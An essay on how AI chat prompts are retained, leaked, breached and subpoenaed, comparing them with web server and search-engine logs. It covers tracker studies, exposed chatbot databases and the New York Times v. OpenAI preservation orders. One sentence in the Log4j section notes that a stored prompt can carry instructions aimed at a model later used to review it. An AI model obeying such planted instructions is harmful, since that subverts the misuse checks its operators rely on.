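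People also have a reason to tell a chatbot more than they would tell a search engine. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) gives the example of a person worried about a cholesterol result. A search engine would direct that person to general information about cholesterol, so typing in the rest of the blood test would help little. A language model can comment on the person's own results, and can do so better if it has all of them.

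A long, personal record linked to an account is more useful for training, advertising and research than a log of page requests, so a company has more reason to keep it. That makes the forecast in step 4 somewhat more plausible, though for reasons that have nothing to do with web logs. The same features also make the record more dangerous to the person it describes, so the permission in step 7 is harder to defend.

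### Search engines as a closer match

A search engine is probably a better comparison than an ordinary web server, because it receives questions from the public and often has a commercial use for them. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) write in *Between search and platform* that search engines store queries to improve their results, personalise them and target advertisements. OpenAI now uses past chats to choose advertisements on some of its European plans, as one would have expected from the history of search engines but not from that of web servers such as Apache.

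European regulators have also noticed the resemblance. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that sets the duties of online services. ChatGPT had reported more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, the threshold at which the DSA's strictest rules can apply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It was the first generative AI service to fall under those rules (Pinsent Masons, *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*). Euronews (2026) reported that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it responds to prompts and can search the web to do so.

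The designation doesn't settle how the rest of ChatGPT should be classified. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the 159.1 million people in the EU who use its search function are only part of its users there, and that the Commission may or may not designate the chat function separately. The designation also doesn't set how long prompts should be kept, since the duties that come with it concern matters such as risk assessments, independent audits and access for researchers.

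Search engines are the better comparison, but a search engine reads the query and often stores it on purpose, so the argument can no longer rest on unread parameters or unchanged defaults. It becomes the simpler argument that companies tend to keep users' words when they can profit from them. That forecast seems defensible to me, but it doesn't depend on full-request logging.

### What the two practices share

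The comparison is stronger than these differences suggest. Web server operators and AI providers both have to decide what to record before they know what will matter. Fielding wanted raw request lines because a pattern in them could reveal a wrong link or a security problem that no single line would show. Anthropic retains text from its most capable models for a similar reason. A request for help with a piece of code may look harmless on its own but not when read with nine earlier ones from the same account, and the provider can't read them together if it has already discarded the first nine.

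This reply is sound, but it supports keeping text only while somebody might still check it. Anthropic normally deletes such text automatically after its retention period, unless there is an investigation or a legal duty to keep it. Fielding's maintenance checks do not justify keeping a three-year-old chat that nobody will ever examine. The uncertainty also applies to harm, since nobody knows in advance which prompt would embarrass or endanger its author if it got out.

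Storage is also cheap, for both prompts and log lines. That removes an obstacle to keeping them but isn't a reason to keep them. Nor is storage cheap for everybody, since Agno mentioned the cost of logging when it switched off its access logs.

A stronger reply is that defaults persist until someone changes them. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) tested LM Studio and Ollama, two programs that let people run language models on their own computers. They put a random identifier in each prompt and later searched the programs' files for it. LM Studio's default installation had written the prompts to a plain-text log, where the researchers could still read them days later. After they turned off a setting called `logSensitiveData` and restarted the program, the same test found nothing. Ollama, with its default settings, had left no prompts in the files they examined.

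LM Studio's log is the closest equivalent in AI to the library's `note`. Many people run a model locally to keep their prompts private. Ibrahim and colleagues saw no sign that either program sent prompts elsewhere, but LM Studio was quietly making a copy that other software under the same user account could read.

Defaults also persist when users would have to change them themselves. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in language models, objects that the major providers' opt-out settings favour collection, and that even a screen asking which of two answers is better can give the company rights over the data. But the same inertia would protect users if the default were to keep less. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), a study of people who use general chatbots for mental health, recommends brief or ephemeral storage of chats as the default, partly because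 it would reduce the developers' own liability. The persistence of defaults therefore helps predict what a program will keep once its default is known, but it gives no reason to expect that the default will be to keep everything.

### Prompting as a request for storage

Lorente and Gardhouse make a legal argument that could support step 7, although their purpose is to show that ChatGPT is a hosting service under the DSA, so that the corresponding duties apply to OpenAI. The DSA defines a hosting service as one that stores information provided by its users and at their request. The "at their request" condition is hard to meet because hardly anyone types a question in order to have it stored.

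They answer that the request can be implicit. Users supply the prompts, and they value being able to look up old conversations, share them and carry on where they left off. ChatGPT can't offer any of this without storing what they wrote, so by using it they ask for storage. The wording of the DSA gives some support. One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start, uses the phrase "direct request" in a passage about making information public, but the definition of hosting doesn't include the word "direct". Lorente and Gardhouse make the same argument about search engines, which need stored queries to deliver the personalised results that people expect.

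Hacker and colleagues, whom Lorente and Gardhouse cite, argued in 2023 that large generative models fall outside the definition of a host because the model produces the text. Lorente and Gardhouse concede this for outputs and base their argument on prompts and on custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and files. So even if they are right, the user has requested storage of only one side of the conversation. Their argument doesn't cover the chatbot's answer about the sister's sleep, even though that answer may repeat most of what the doctor wrote.

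The argument is fairly convincing for an ordinary saved chat, but much less so for a temporary chat, which OpenAI may still keep for up to 30 days. Lorente and Gardhouse mention this period as an example of how retention depends on settings, but it is also a problem for them, because a user who chooses a temporary chat has come close to asking OpenAI not to keep it. Keeping a copy may still be justified, but on grounds of safety rather than the user's choice.

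The argument is even weaker for calls through an API. Lorente and Gardhouse say that the service "cannot function meaningfully without retaining prior user input", but a developer's program can send the earlier turns with each request, and the provider can answer without storing anything. Bedrock has a mode that works this way. One of its interfaces also has a `store` setting, but AWS warns that turning it off does not guarantee zero retention. With some models, the text may still be kept for safety review. It would be odd to call this storage at the customer's request, since the customer declined it and can't retrieve the text.

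A user who wants to continue a conversation tomorrow has asked the provider to keep it until then, or perhaps until she deletes it. She has not obviously asked for an employee to read it or for a model to train on it. OpenAI's terms may allow the company to use her text to develop new services unless she opts out, but she can accept those terms without requesting that use.

### From common practice to permission

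Without an implied request, step 7 has to rely on the acceptance of web logging. The fact that a practice is common can be some evidence that it is all right, provided that the people who follow it have thought about it and the people it affects know enough to object. Web logging meets neither condition well. Richard Smith said in 2003 that most operators gave it no thought, and a visitor to the library's site never sees the log. When Everyman did object, the first answer was that operators could already change the setting. Few of them did, but this is better evidence that defaults persist than that visitors were content.

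Web operators customarily log request lines but not bodies. An appeal to custom would therefore excuse keeping a search term in an address, but it would equally excuse a rule against keeping prompts. Anyone who wants to follow only half of the custom needs a further reason, such as security, and has to show that it holds for prompts in its own right. That means explaining why looking for misuse requires keeping the doctor's letter, for how long, and who gets to read it. The web's example doesn't help with any of this. Anyone who claims that providers *should* keep everything also has to show that the benefits exceed the harm to people like the sister, who never used the service.

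The web does support the modest prediction that text tends to accumulate wherever software writes it by default and nobody has a pressing reason to look. A company worried about its prompts therefore has reason to check debugging logs, gateways and programs on employees' computers, even if its contract with the model provider is strict. For the large providers' main stores, the providers' stated purposes, customer demands and legal duties are better guides than Apache's configuration.

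The web's experience with stored text is more useful for this comparison than its logging convention. Web servers have logged query strings for more than thirty years, and in that time outsiders have found them, courts have asked for them and researchers have studied them. Whether stored text is found, requested or studied depends mainly on what it contains, how long it is kept and who can reach it, and much less on why it was first stored.

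## Accidental exposure of logged and stored text

A web address is copied to many places besides the server's log, along with any private text in its query string, without anyone having to break in. Security specialists generally treat this as a fault in the website. *CWE-598*, an entry in the catalogue of common software weaknesses kept by the American non-profit MITRE, covers any web application that uses the GET method and puts sensitive information in the query string. The entry dates from 2006, and its one example from real software is a discussion platform that leaked private information this way.

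### Keeping secrets out of addresses

Some parameters do more direct damage than a search for insomnia, which may embarrass someone. OWASP gives an example address with a parameter called `authz_token`, a code that shows the server that the user is allowed in. Anyone who can read the log while the code is valid may be able to copy it and act as that user. Encrypting the connection doesn't prevent this, but making the code expire quickly helps, since a code that works for an hour is useless to someone who reads the log a day later. How long the log is kept matters more for ordinary text, because a search for insomnia is just as revealing after a year.

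MITRE recommends sending sensitive information by POST, which puts it in the request body and keeps it out of the standard log formats. A site that can't change its addresses can instead remove sensitive values before the server writes the log line. The library could log `/search?q=[removed]`, which would still show that somebody had searched. It is safer to list the parameters that the server may log in full and remove the values of all others, because a list of forbidden parameters would miss `note`, which nobody at the library knows exists. Cleaning a log afterwards is less reliable because backups and other systems may already have the original.

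A site can also send browsers a `Referrer-Policy` header, which sets how much of an address they pass on. By default, current browsers give other sites only the name of the site the visitor came from, without the path or query string. Within one site they still pass the full address, which is how "insomnia" could get back into the library's log. A stricter policy prevents that, but an analytics script can still read the address directly from the page.

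Since June 2026 developers have had another option. Reschke, Snell and Bishop (2026), in *The HTTP QUERY Method*, define a method for searches that carries the search terms in the body. The IETF published it as a Proposed Standard, the first level of its standards track. According to InfoQ (2026), it is the first new standard method since 2010. The library's search would look like this:

```
QUERY /search HTTP/1.1
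Host: library.example
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

q=insomnia&note=for+my+sister
```

The Common Log Format would record only the first of these lines. POST would have the same effect, but a POST request may change something on the server, such as placing an order, so software can't safely repeat it after a failure. A QUERY request by definition only asks for information, so software can retry it automatically and reuse a stored response.

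Reschke and colleagues proposed the new method partly because servers and intermediaries are more likely to log an address than the content of a request. The method also lets the server return an address for the results, which the visitor could bookmark, and they advise leaving sensitive parts of the query out of that address. If the library returned `/search?q=insomnia`, the word would appear in the log again when the visitor opened the bookmark.

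POST and QUERY keep text out of logs only because most logging software ignores request bodies. A search sent by either method would still be logged by software that records bodies, as Cloudflare's AI gateway does by default.

### Log4j

Logged text can do harm even if nobody reads it. Log4j, an Apache project separate from the web server, is a free library that many Java programs use to write their logs. Programmers could put a marked expression in a log message, and Log4j would replace it with a value such as a setting. In December 2021 it became widely known that Log4j also acted on expressions that came from outside, for example in a search term or in the header that names the visitor's browser. One type of expression made the library contact another computer. An attacker could send such an expression to a server and, when the server logged it, make the server load and run the attacker's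 code.

The damage happened while Log4j was handling the message, so deleting the logs sooner would not have helped. Apache's developers had to stop Log4j from interpreting such text. Text in the library's `note` parameter can likewise affect the software that records it, even if the search program never reads it. AI providers may face a related problem if they use a language model to check stored prompts for misuse, since a prompt can contain instructions meant for whichever model reads it later.

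### Prompts in addresses and page titles

Most prompts travel in the request body, so they avoid the weakness in MITRE's catalogue. But ChatGPT also accepts a prompt in a `q` parameter, as eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Bugs Put Private Data at Risk* mentions. If the library visitor sends her sister a link such as `chatgpt.com/?q=insomnia+after+divorce`, opening it puts the question in the request line and may also leave it in the sister's browser history.

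Prompts can also get into web addresses and page titles after they reach the chatbot. Jazlan, Wang and colleagues tested the websites of 20 popular chatbots for this in April 2026 (*Tracking Conversations*, 2026). They opened a new account with each, typed "pregnancy test near me", and recorded what the browser sent. They used Chrome because it doesn't block trackers. They searched the recordings for the prompt, the chat's title and web address, and the test user's name and email address, including encoded and hashed versions.

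Seventeen of the 20 chatbots sent some information to at least one outside company. Fifteen sent the conversation's address or identifier, to a total of 29 destinations. An identifier lets the recipient recognise the same chat later without revealing its text, but if the address opens without a login, the recipient could read the chat. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent the prompt and parts of the answer in readable form to Microsoft Clarity, a session-replay tool that records what appears on visitors' screens so that designers can see how people use a site. All three chatbots' privacy policies listed some outside recipients but not Clarity.

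Genspark also displayed a Google map, which it loaded from an address ending in `search?q=pregnancy+test+near+me`. This sent the user's prompt to Google in a query string, much like the search in the library's catalogue. Jazlan and colleagues point out that Genspark could have looked up the location on its own server and sent Google only the coordinates.

Seven of the chatbots offered a private mode, and in these modes the researchers saw no prompts, titles, names or email addresses go to outside companies. They counted 178 pairings between a chatbot and an outside domain across all 20 chatbots, and 13 across the seven in private mode, so the two totals are not directly comparable. The private recordings also began later, when the private chat was opened, so they would have missed an email address that the page sent while first loading.

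*Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2027), released in October 2026 ahead of formal publication, tested more chatbots and used each for longer. Its 42 platforms included 17 for health, law or education. Between 6 and 20 May 2026, the researchers asked each chatbot two questions in separate chats and then moved between the chats. They examined some platforms more closely with a modified browser that records which script reads which part of a page. Twenty-one platforms sent conversation titles to trackers, and nine sent complete prompts. One test prompt that leaked from health chatbots began "I've been feeling really anxious and having trouble sleeping lately".

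Most of the titles leaked through analytics scripts that report the title of a web page, as they would on any other site. After the user's first question, the chatbot generates a short title for the conversation, such as "Sister's insomnia after divorce", and uses it as the page title. When a user went back to an earlier conversation, all nine chatbots in this part of the study sent its title to an outside company. One of them, Writesonic, also sent a conversation's title to Google Analytics again when a user deleted it.

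You.com is a recent example of the weakness that MITRE describes. It put the user's prompt in the page's address, where any tracker that collects addresses would pick it up. Bekos and colleagues found that each prompt they submitted was sent to Google in an average of 92 requests.

Of the 13 general-purpose chatbots that leaked conversation titles or prompts, 11 also sent the account's email address to a tracker, sometimes hashed. Eight of those 11 sent the address and the title or prompt to the same company.

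The researchers used free accounts in the eastern United States and accepted all cookies, so someone in Europe who refuses them might see fewer leaks. They also measured what the tracking companies received, not whether anyone there read it. Both studies recorded only browser traffic, so they would have missed anything a chatbot company's own servers sent to advertisers. Results also change quickly. In April, Jazlan and colleagues saw Genspark send complete prompts to outside companies, while in May Bekos and colleagues saw it send only titles to trackers. Genspark may have changed its site, or the different questions may have produced different pages.

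OpenAI and xAI removed the trackers in question from ChatGPT and Grok before Bekos and colleagues submitted their paper. The researchers notified the other platforms. TheLawGPT changed its tracker's settings, and six others acknowledged the report or passed it to the relevant team. Users have filed class-action complaints against OpenAI and Perplexity over such transfers.

A shorter retention window at the chatbot company would not have prevented any of this, because the tracker receives its copy while the user is still on the page and keeps it under its own retention rules. Using a neutral page title such as "Chat" or hiding the conversation from session-replay tools would do more to prevent such exposure.

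### Conversations in search results

Many chatbots let users share a conversation through a link. The link opens a public page, which stays more or less private as long as nobody posts the address and no search engine lists it. In 2025, ChatGPT's sharing window also had a box labelled "Make this chat discoverable", which a user had to tick after creating the link (Constantinescu, 2025, *OpenAI Pulls 'Make Chat Discoverable' Feature from ChatGPT to Safeguard Privacy*). The magazine Fast Company found nearly 4,500 of these chats on Google (The Washington Times, 2025), though the total may well have been higher because this count came from a single search.

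After a growing number of complaints, OpenAI removed the option to make ChatGPT conversations discoverable on Google at the end of July, calling it a "short-lived experiment" (Morris, 2025, *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*). It also began working to have the chats removed from search engines, according to Search Engine Land. In August, Fortune (2025) reported that shared Grok conversations were appearing on Google too.

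Users had opted in, and Fortune notes that the window included a warning about search results. But some of the chats contained highly personal information, and probably not everyone who ticked the box wanted strangers to find their chats. The programmer Simon Willison took the episode as evidence that privacy choices are hard to design (Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog*).

Deleting old chats from users' histories would have helped only if it also deleted the shared pages. An expiry date on each link would have been more useful, since people often share a chat for an immediate purpose. The links would have to expire quickly, because search engines can list a page within days and anyone who finds it can copy it.

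Prompts reached Google by another route later in 2025. Some website owners found them in Google Search Console, a tool that shows owners which searches brought up their pages. Jason Packer, an analytics consultant who reported the problem, noticed queries that were much longer and more personal than ordinary searches. OpenAI said it had fixed a fault affecting a small number of searches. Here too, OpenAI's retention window did not limit the exposure, because the text was already in Google's records and visible to the owners of unrelated sites.

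### Open databases and intruders

Retention matters more when an outsider gains access to a company's stored user text. Suppose a service receives *m* messages a day and keeps each one for *w* days. Someone who copies the whole store once gets about *m* × *w* messages, so halving *w* halves the number copied. Someone who keeps access for *d* days and also copies new messages as they arrive gets about *m* × (*w* + *d*).

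If a service receives 1,000 messages a day and keeps each one for 30 days, someone who copies its database once gets 30,000 messages. An intruder who stays for 120 days gets those plus the 120,000 that arrive during the intrusion, or 150,000 in total. If the service stored nothing, the person copying the database would find it empty, but an intruder able to read live traffic would still get 120,000 messages. Shorter retention therefore protects well against a database left open by mistake, but much less against a long intrusion.

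In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz contacted the company. The oldest entries were from 6 January, about three weeks before Wiz published its findings, so deleting logs after 30 days, as many providers do, would not have removed any of them. Most would have been gone if DeepSeek had deleted its logs after one or two days.

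A larger exposure in early 2026 involved Chat & Ask AI, an app that connects users to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, an independent researcher known as Harry gained access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. The files contained complete chat histories with the time of each chat, and some users had asked about suicide. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) gives the same totals, which also come from the researcher.

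Default settings were again part of the cause. The app stored its data with Firebase, a Google service for app developers. 404 Media reports that Firebase's defaults made it easy for anyone to register as an "authenticated" user and reach the data. Harry copied a sample of a million messages from 60,000 users to analyse.

Shorter retention would probably have reduced this exposure a great deal, since the app had kept everything its users wrote. Some users would have lost old conversations they wanted, though the app could have stored those on their phones. The retention limits that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set for themselves did not cover the exposed copies, which belonged to the app.

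In October 2026 the news site Cybernews found an exposed store of files belonging to 302.ai, a company that offers access to many AI models. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that the store held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 logs of AI chats, and that nobody had confirmed any malicious access. The headline of Fadilpašić's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* (2026) gives a slightly higher total. Chat logs were less than one per cent of the files, so a deletion rule that covered only users' chat histories could easily have missed them. A shorter retention period for the whole store would have removed any files older than the limit.

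None of these cases required much skill from the person who found the data. The Dragos test of zero-retention promises, which ran from July to November 2026, also caught people who had broken in. HD Moore's team at Dragos baited each prompt with a secret, such as a password or the key to an empty Amazon cloud account. According to Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, each secret went to one provider in one prompt, and Moore controlled the systems where anyone would have to try it, so if someone did, he knew which provider had received it.

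*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports break-ins at three providers and the theft of prompts. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, writes that none of the providers knew about the intruders until Dragos told them, and that the earliest break-in dated to mid-July. Resellers had also read prompts and passed them to companies that should not have received them.

Dragos sells security products and has some interest in alarming results, but the method is sound because nobody could plausibly guess a password that existed only in one prompt. It is likely to miss some thefts, because someone who stole a prompt to read about a stranger's illness would have no reason to try the password in it, and Moore's team would have seen nothing. The use of a secret also doesn't show by itself whether the thief took it from a stored copy or from live traffic. Shorter retention would have helped only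 if the thief took a stored copy, and only if the companies handling the prompt had deleted their copies on time.

The intermediary OpenRouter responded on 22 November. According to Cornelißen, it removed three providers from its service, stopped offering 125 model endpoints as eligible for zero retention, and said it had notified every customer who might have been affected. OpenRouter also said that nobody had broken into its own systems.

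## Courts and police: compelled access to stored text

While an intruder can copy only the text that a company still holds, a court can order the company to stop deleting text and then to hand some of it over. An American court ordered OpenAI to do both in 2025. Courts had dealt with similar demands for web records nearly twenty years earlier.

### Google's search queries

In 2005 the US government was defending the Child Online Protection Act, a law meant to keep children away from harmful material on commercial websites. By then the case depended on whether filtering software would work as well as the law. To test filters, the government wanted a realistic collection of web pages, so it sent subpoenas (formal demands for evidence) to Google, AOL, Yahoo and Microsoft. None of the companies was a party to the case, and the government didn't suspect any particular user of wrongdoing.

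The U.S. government asked Google for every address in its search index and every query that users had typed in June and July 2005. The three other companies it asked for data appeared to comply, but Google refused. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Gonzales v. Google, Inc* (2006), the government first reduced its demand to a million addresses and one week of queries, and then to 50,000 addresses and 5,000 queries. Judge James Ware ordered Google to hand over the addresses but not the queries.

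Ware's main reason was that the government didn't need both samples, since either would give it a list of pages to run through the filters, and the second wasn't worth the damage to users' trust in Google. He doubted that users could reasonably expect Google to keep their queries from the government, because Google's privacy policy protected only information that identified them. But the government's expert had said that over a quarter of searches were for pornography, and Ware inferred that some users expected privacy anyway.

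Ware then raised users' privacy on his own initiative. The government had asked for the text of the queries without names or network addresses, and argued that text alone could not identify anyone. Ware replied that people search for their own names and credit card numbers, and gave the example of a query that combined a user's name with a late abortion in San Jose. He also worried that if officials saw a query about placing a bomb at the White House, they might have to act on it despite any court rule limiting the use of the evidence. He didn't have to settle either question, because he had already refused the government's request for the queries. Google (2006) called the ruling "a clear victory for our users" but acknowledged that privacy had not been the most significant legal issue.

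### YouTube's viewing logs

Users' records were more central to a case in 2008. The media company Viacom and other copyright owners had sued YouTube and its owner, Google, over pirated clips, and they asked for YouTube's logging database. For each viewing, it recorded the video, the time, and the viewer's login name and network address. The database held about 12 terabytes and was the only record of how often people had watched each video in a given period.

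In *Viacom International Inc. v. YouTube Inc.* (2008), Judge Louis Stanton ordered YouTube to hand over all the viewing data. The plaintiffs wanted to compare the popularity of infringing and non-infringing videos, which could help show that piracy drew people to the site. Stanton called the privacy concerns "speculative", reasoning that login names were pseudonyms and that a Google engineer had written on the company's blog that a network address usually can't identify a person without additional information.

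Stanton refused to order disclosure of Google's search code, partly because the confidentiality rules in the case, though extensive, were "not as safe as nondisclosure". He didn't apply this reasoning to the viewing logs, although it seems to fit them just as well. He also refused to release videos that users had marked private, because the Electronic Communications Privacy Act bars a storage service from revealing the contents of its customers' communications in a civil case. The act did not protect those videos' view counts.

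The plaintiffs soon agreed to accept data in which YouTube had replaced every login name, network address and visitor number with a unique substitute. Stanton signed the agreement on 17 July, and the docket entry in *Viacom International, Inc. et al v. Youtube, Inc. et al* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2008) cites "certain user privacy concerns". The agreement covered most users, according to EFF, a digital rights group that had argued that the original order violated the First Amendment and a video privacy law.

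Search Engine Land's *Hold On — Issues Remain Over Google & Viacom's Deal* pointed out that the substitutes still linked everything one person had watched. If an anonymous user searches for "Julie Fielding's Homecoming Party" and then watches it, a reader can guess who she is. The article also asked why Viacom needed a user column. This is a good objection, since views can be counted without knowing who watched.

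### The order to stop deleting ChatGPT logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, accusing them of copying its articles to train their models and of offering competing products. Other newspapers and many authors brought similar cases, and a federal court in Manhattan combined them. In American civil cases, each side must give the other relevant evidence before trial, in a stage called discovery. Meanwhile, OpenAI was deleting chats on its usual schedule.

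On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge in charge of discovery, ordered OpenAI to preserve "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. Willison quotes the main paragraph of the two-page order in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*. A few days later Wang refused to reconsider. She thought it was too early to decide whether the burden was proportionate or whether deletion would bias a later sample, as Maatman, Donoho and Ryan explain in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

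The possible bias was a serious reason for the order. If people who use ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall tend to delete the chat afterwards, the surviving chats would understate the conduct the newspaper is suing over. Nobody knew whether users did this, and it would be impossible to find out if OpenAI kept deleting the chats.

OpenAI objected that the order was "vastly overbroad" and forced it to break its promises to users, as Brad Lightcap, then its chief operating officer, wrote in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). He said the plaintiffs were speculating that they might find something useful. OpenAI appealed to Sidney Stein, the district judge who reviews Wang's rulings, and he rejected its objection in June.

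The order applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and to ordinary API customers. It didn't apply to ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu plans, and Wang confirmed at a hearing on 27 May that Enterprise was excluded. API customers with zero data retention (ZDR) were also unaffected, because OpenAI had not stored their text.

On 9 October Wang approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's duty to keep new data as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving data from certain accounts, which Willison (2025) describes in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* as flagged by the Times. OpenAI says that the remaining data dates from April to September 2025 and that only a small, audited legal and security team can access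 it.

If the library visitor had deleted her chat about her sister's insomnia on 14 May 2025, OpenAI would normally have erased it by mid-June. Under the October agreement, OpenAI would still have had the chat that autumn, unless she had written from one of the excluded European countries.

### The demand for 20 million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read some of the logs. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) reports that the publishers later asked for 120 million and accepted OpenAI's counteroffer of 20 million. OpenAI drew these from chats it had kept from December 2022 to November 2024, so the sample included none of the deleted chats that OpenAI had to save in 2025.

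In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. One of its search methods, n-gram matching, looks for runs of words that a chat shares with an article. On 7 November, in *In re OpenAI*, Wang instead ordered the company to hand over all 20 million conversations. She thought two safeguards protected the users: a protective order, which restricts how the parties may use the evidence, and OpenAI's "exhaustive de-identification" of the logs. She also cited a California case in which Anthropic had to produce a sample of five million records.

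A week later OpenAI (2025) told her that its de-identification would leave in a good deal of private information, because the process was not designed to remove details that don't directly identify anyone, such as medical facts or confidential source code. It might remove the sister's name but would leave the account of her insomnia and her divorce. OpenAI also pointed out that Anthropic had offered its five million records without filtering them for relevance, so the California judge had never ruled on whether to force a company to hand over unfiltered records. Each of Anthropic's records was a single prompt and its output, whereas each of OpenAI's was a conversation, which could contain many such pairs.

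OpenAI also cited an estimate by the publishers' own expert that between 0.001% and 0.006% of the sample, or 200 to 1,200 conversations, contained relevant information. It argued that the publishers' lawyers and consultants had no legitimate reason to read the rest, and that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant emails. It added that the Times had resisted producing 82,150 of its own logs, calling the request disproportionate.

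The publishers had a good answer on relevance. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. A court deciding whether it applies considers the effect on the market for the original work. A chatbot that summarises an article in new words might replace the newspaper for some readers without repeating any of its sentences, and a search for matching words would miss this. Wang accepted that even logs with no copied text could be relevant to the defence. A sample of all kinds of conversation also shows how much of ChatGPT's use competes with journalism, which a selection of suspicious chats can't do.

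OpenAI had also made its users' behaviour an issue in the case. In 2024 it told the court that the Times had manipulated prompts to make ChatGPT repeat articles, and that people don't use the product that way. The publishers could hardly test this claim without records of how people did use it, which only OpenAI had. Under its plan, OpenAI would have run the search itself, although it had the most to lose from a match.

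Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026, finding them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). Under this lenient test, a judge can uphold an order that he might not have made himself. Stein called users' privacy interests "sincere" but thought that the limited sample, the de-identification and the protective order were enough. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretapped telephone calls. Stein replied that OpenAI's users, unlike people whose phones are tapped, had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to the company. Submitting them to OpenAI did not clearly mean agreeing to let a newspaper's lawyers read them.

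OpenAI (2025) told Stein in December that Wang had also ordered it to give the authors who were suing it the same 20 million logs that went to the newspapers. OpenAI says it has complied, and that its access controls stop the Times from copying or printing anything not directly relevant to the case.

*Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a commentary on the November order, called both of Wang's safeguards, de-identification and the protective order, "nonsense" because people can often link supposedly anonymous data back to individuals. The criticism is fair for de-identification but less so for the protective order, since a lawyer who would face a judge's penalties for misusing a chat is less dangerous than a stranger with a public download. The protective order still depends on everyone with access following the rules.

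In 2006 Ware refused to order the release of 5,000 bare search queries, yet Wang and Stein ordered the release of 20 million conversations. The difference may reflect the companies' roles in the cases rather than a decline in judges' concern for privacy. Google was an outsider to a dispute about filters, and the government could get its test pages another way. OpenAI was the defendant, and the chats were direct evidence of what its product did. An AI company sued over its model's answers is in much the same position as YouTube was in 2008. The comparison is imperfect because a private chat looks more like a private video, which Stanton protected under the communications act, than like a viewing record. Wang's November order doesn't mention that act.

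### What both sides did with the logs

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs predate a filter that OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected books and articles. Later logs would presumably understate how often the model copied before the filter.

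In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for what they called "discovery misconduct", as O'Brien and Noveck (2026) reported in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*. The publishers accused OpenAI of deleting ChatGPT logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search for their articles, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. These allegations help explain why the publishers didn't want to rely on OpenAI's searches.

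OpenAI has also used the logs in its defense. In an October 2026 brief, it said that its expert had found 24 instances of verbatim copying in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000, and that the publishers' experts had found similarly low rates (PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026)).

Microsoft made the same argument about 8.2 million conversations with its Copilot chatbot, selected by the parties for mentioning the publishers' websites. An expert for the publishers found that 59,545 of the conversations, or 0.7%, shared at least 16 words with news content that Copilot had drawn on (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims*). The Times rejects Microsoft's conclusion. Its lawyer says the evidence shows the companies using its journalism to build products that can replace the newspaper,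 which a count of matching words doesn't measure.

The judge had still not ruled on fair use at the beginning of November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). The publishers' case for a large random sample looks stronger than in 2025, because OpenAI now relies on one to show that copying is rare. It is less clear that so many people needed access to the full text. A neutral expert could have run both sides' searches on OpenAI's machines and released only the results and the matching chats, though this would have made it harder for the publishers to look for things they hadn't thought of in advance.

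### Deleted text and text never stored

A retention window is a company's own rule, and a court can suspend it. Stored text then accumulates, as it does for an intruder who stays for months. The order against OpenAI ran for 136 days, from 13 May to 26 September. With a 30-day window, 166 days' worth of messages would be stored by the end, and a one-day window would reduce that only by about a sixth, to 137.

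Text that a company never stores is much safer, because there is nothing to preserve or hand over. Ware noted in 2006 that, as a general rule, a company outside a case doesn't have to create documents to serve as evidence. OpenAI was a party to its case, but Wang's order also covered only data that the company would otherwise have deleted. A court might conceivably order a provider to start recording text that it has never kept, but that would be a much bigger step than telling it to stop deleting.

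ChatGPT Enterprise customers were exempt from the order for a different reason from ZDR customers. OpenAI stores Enterprise chats, and they were exempt only because the court excluded them. Another court might include them. Even under ZDR, an opposing party can demand any flagged text that the provider has kept, or a gateway's copy. If customers store the text themselves, as some newer arrangements require, the opposing party can demand it from them.

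### Warrants, disclosures and privilege

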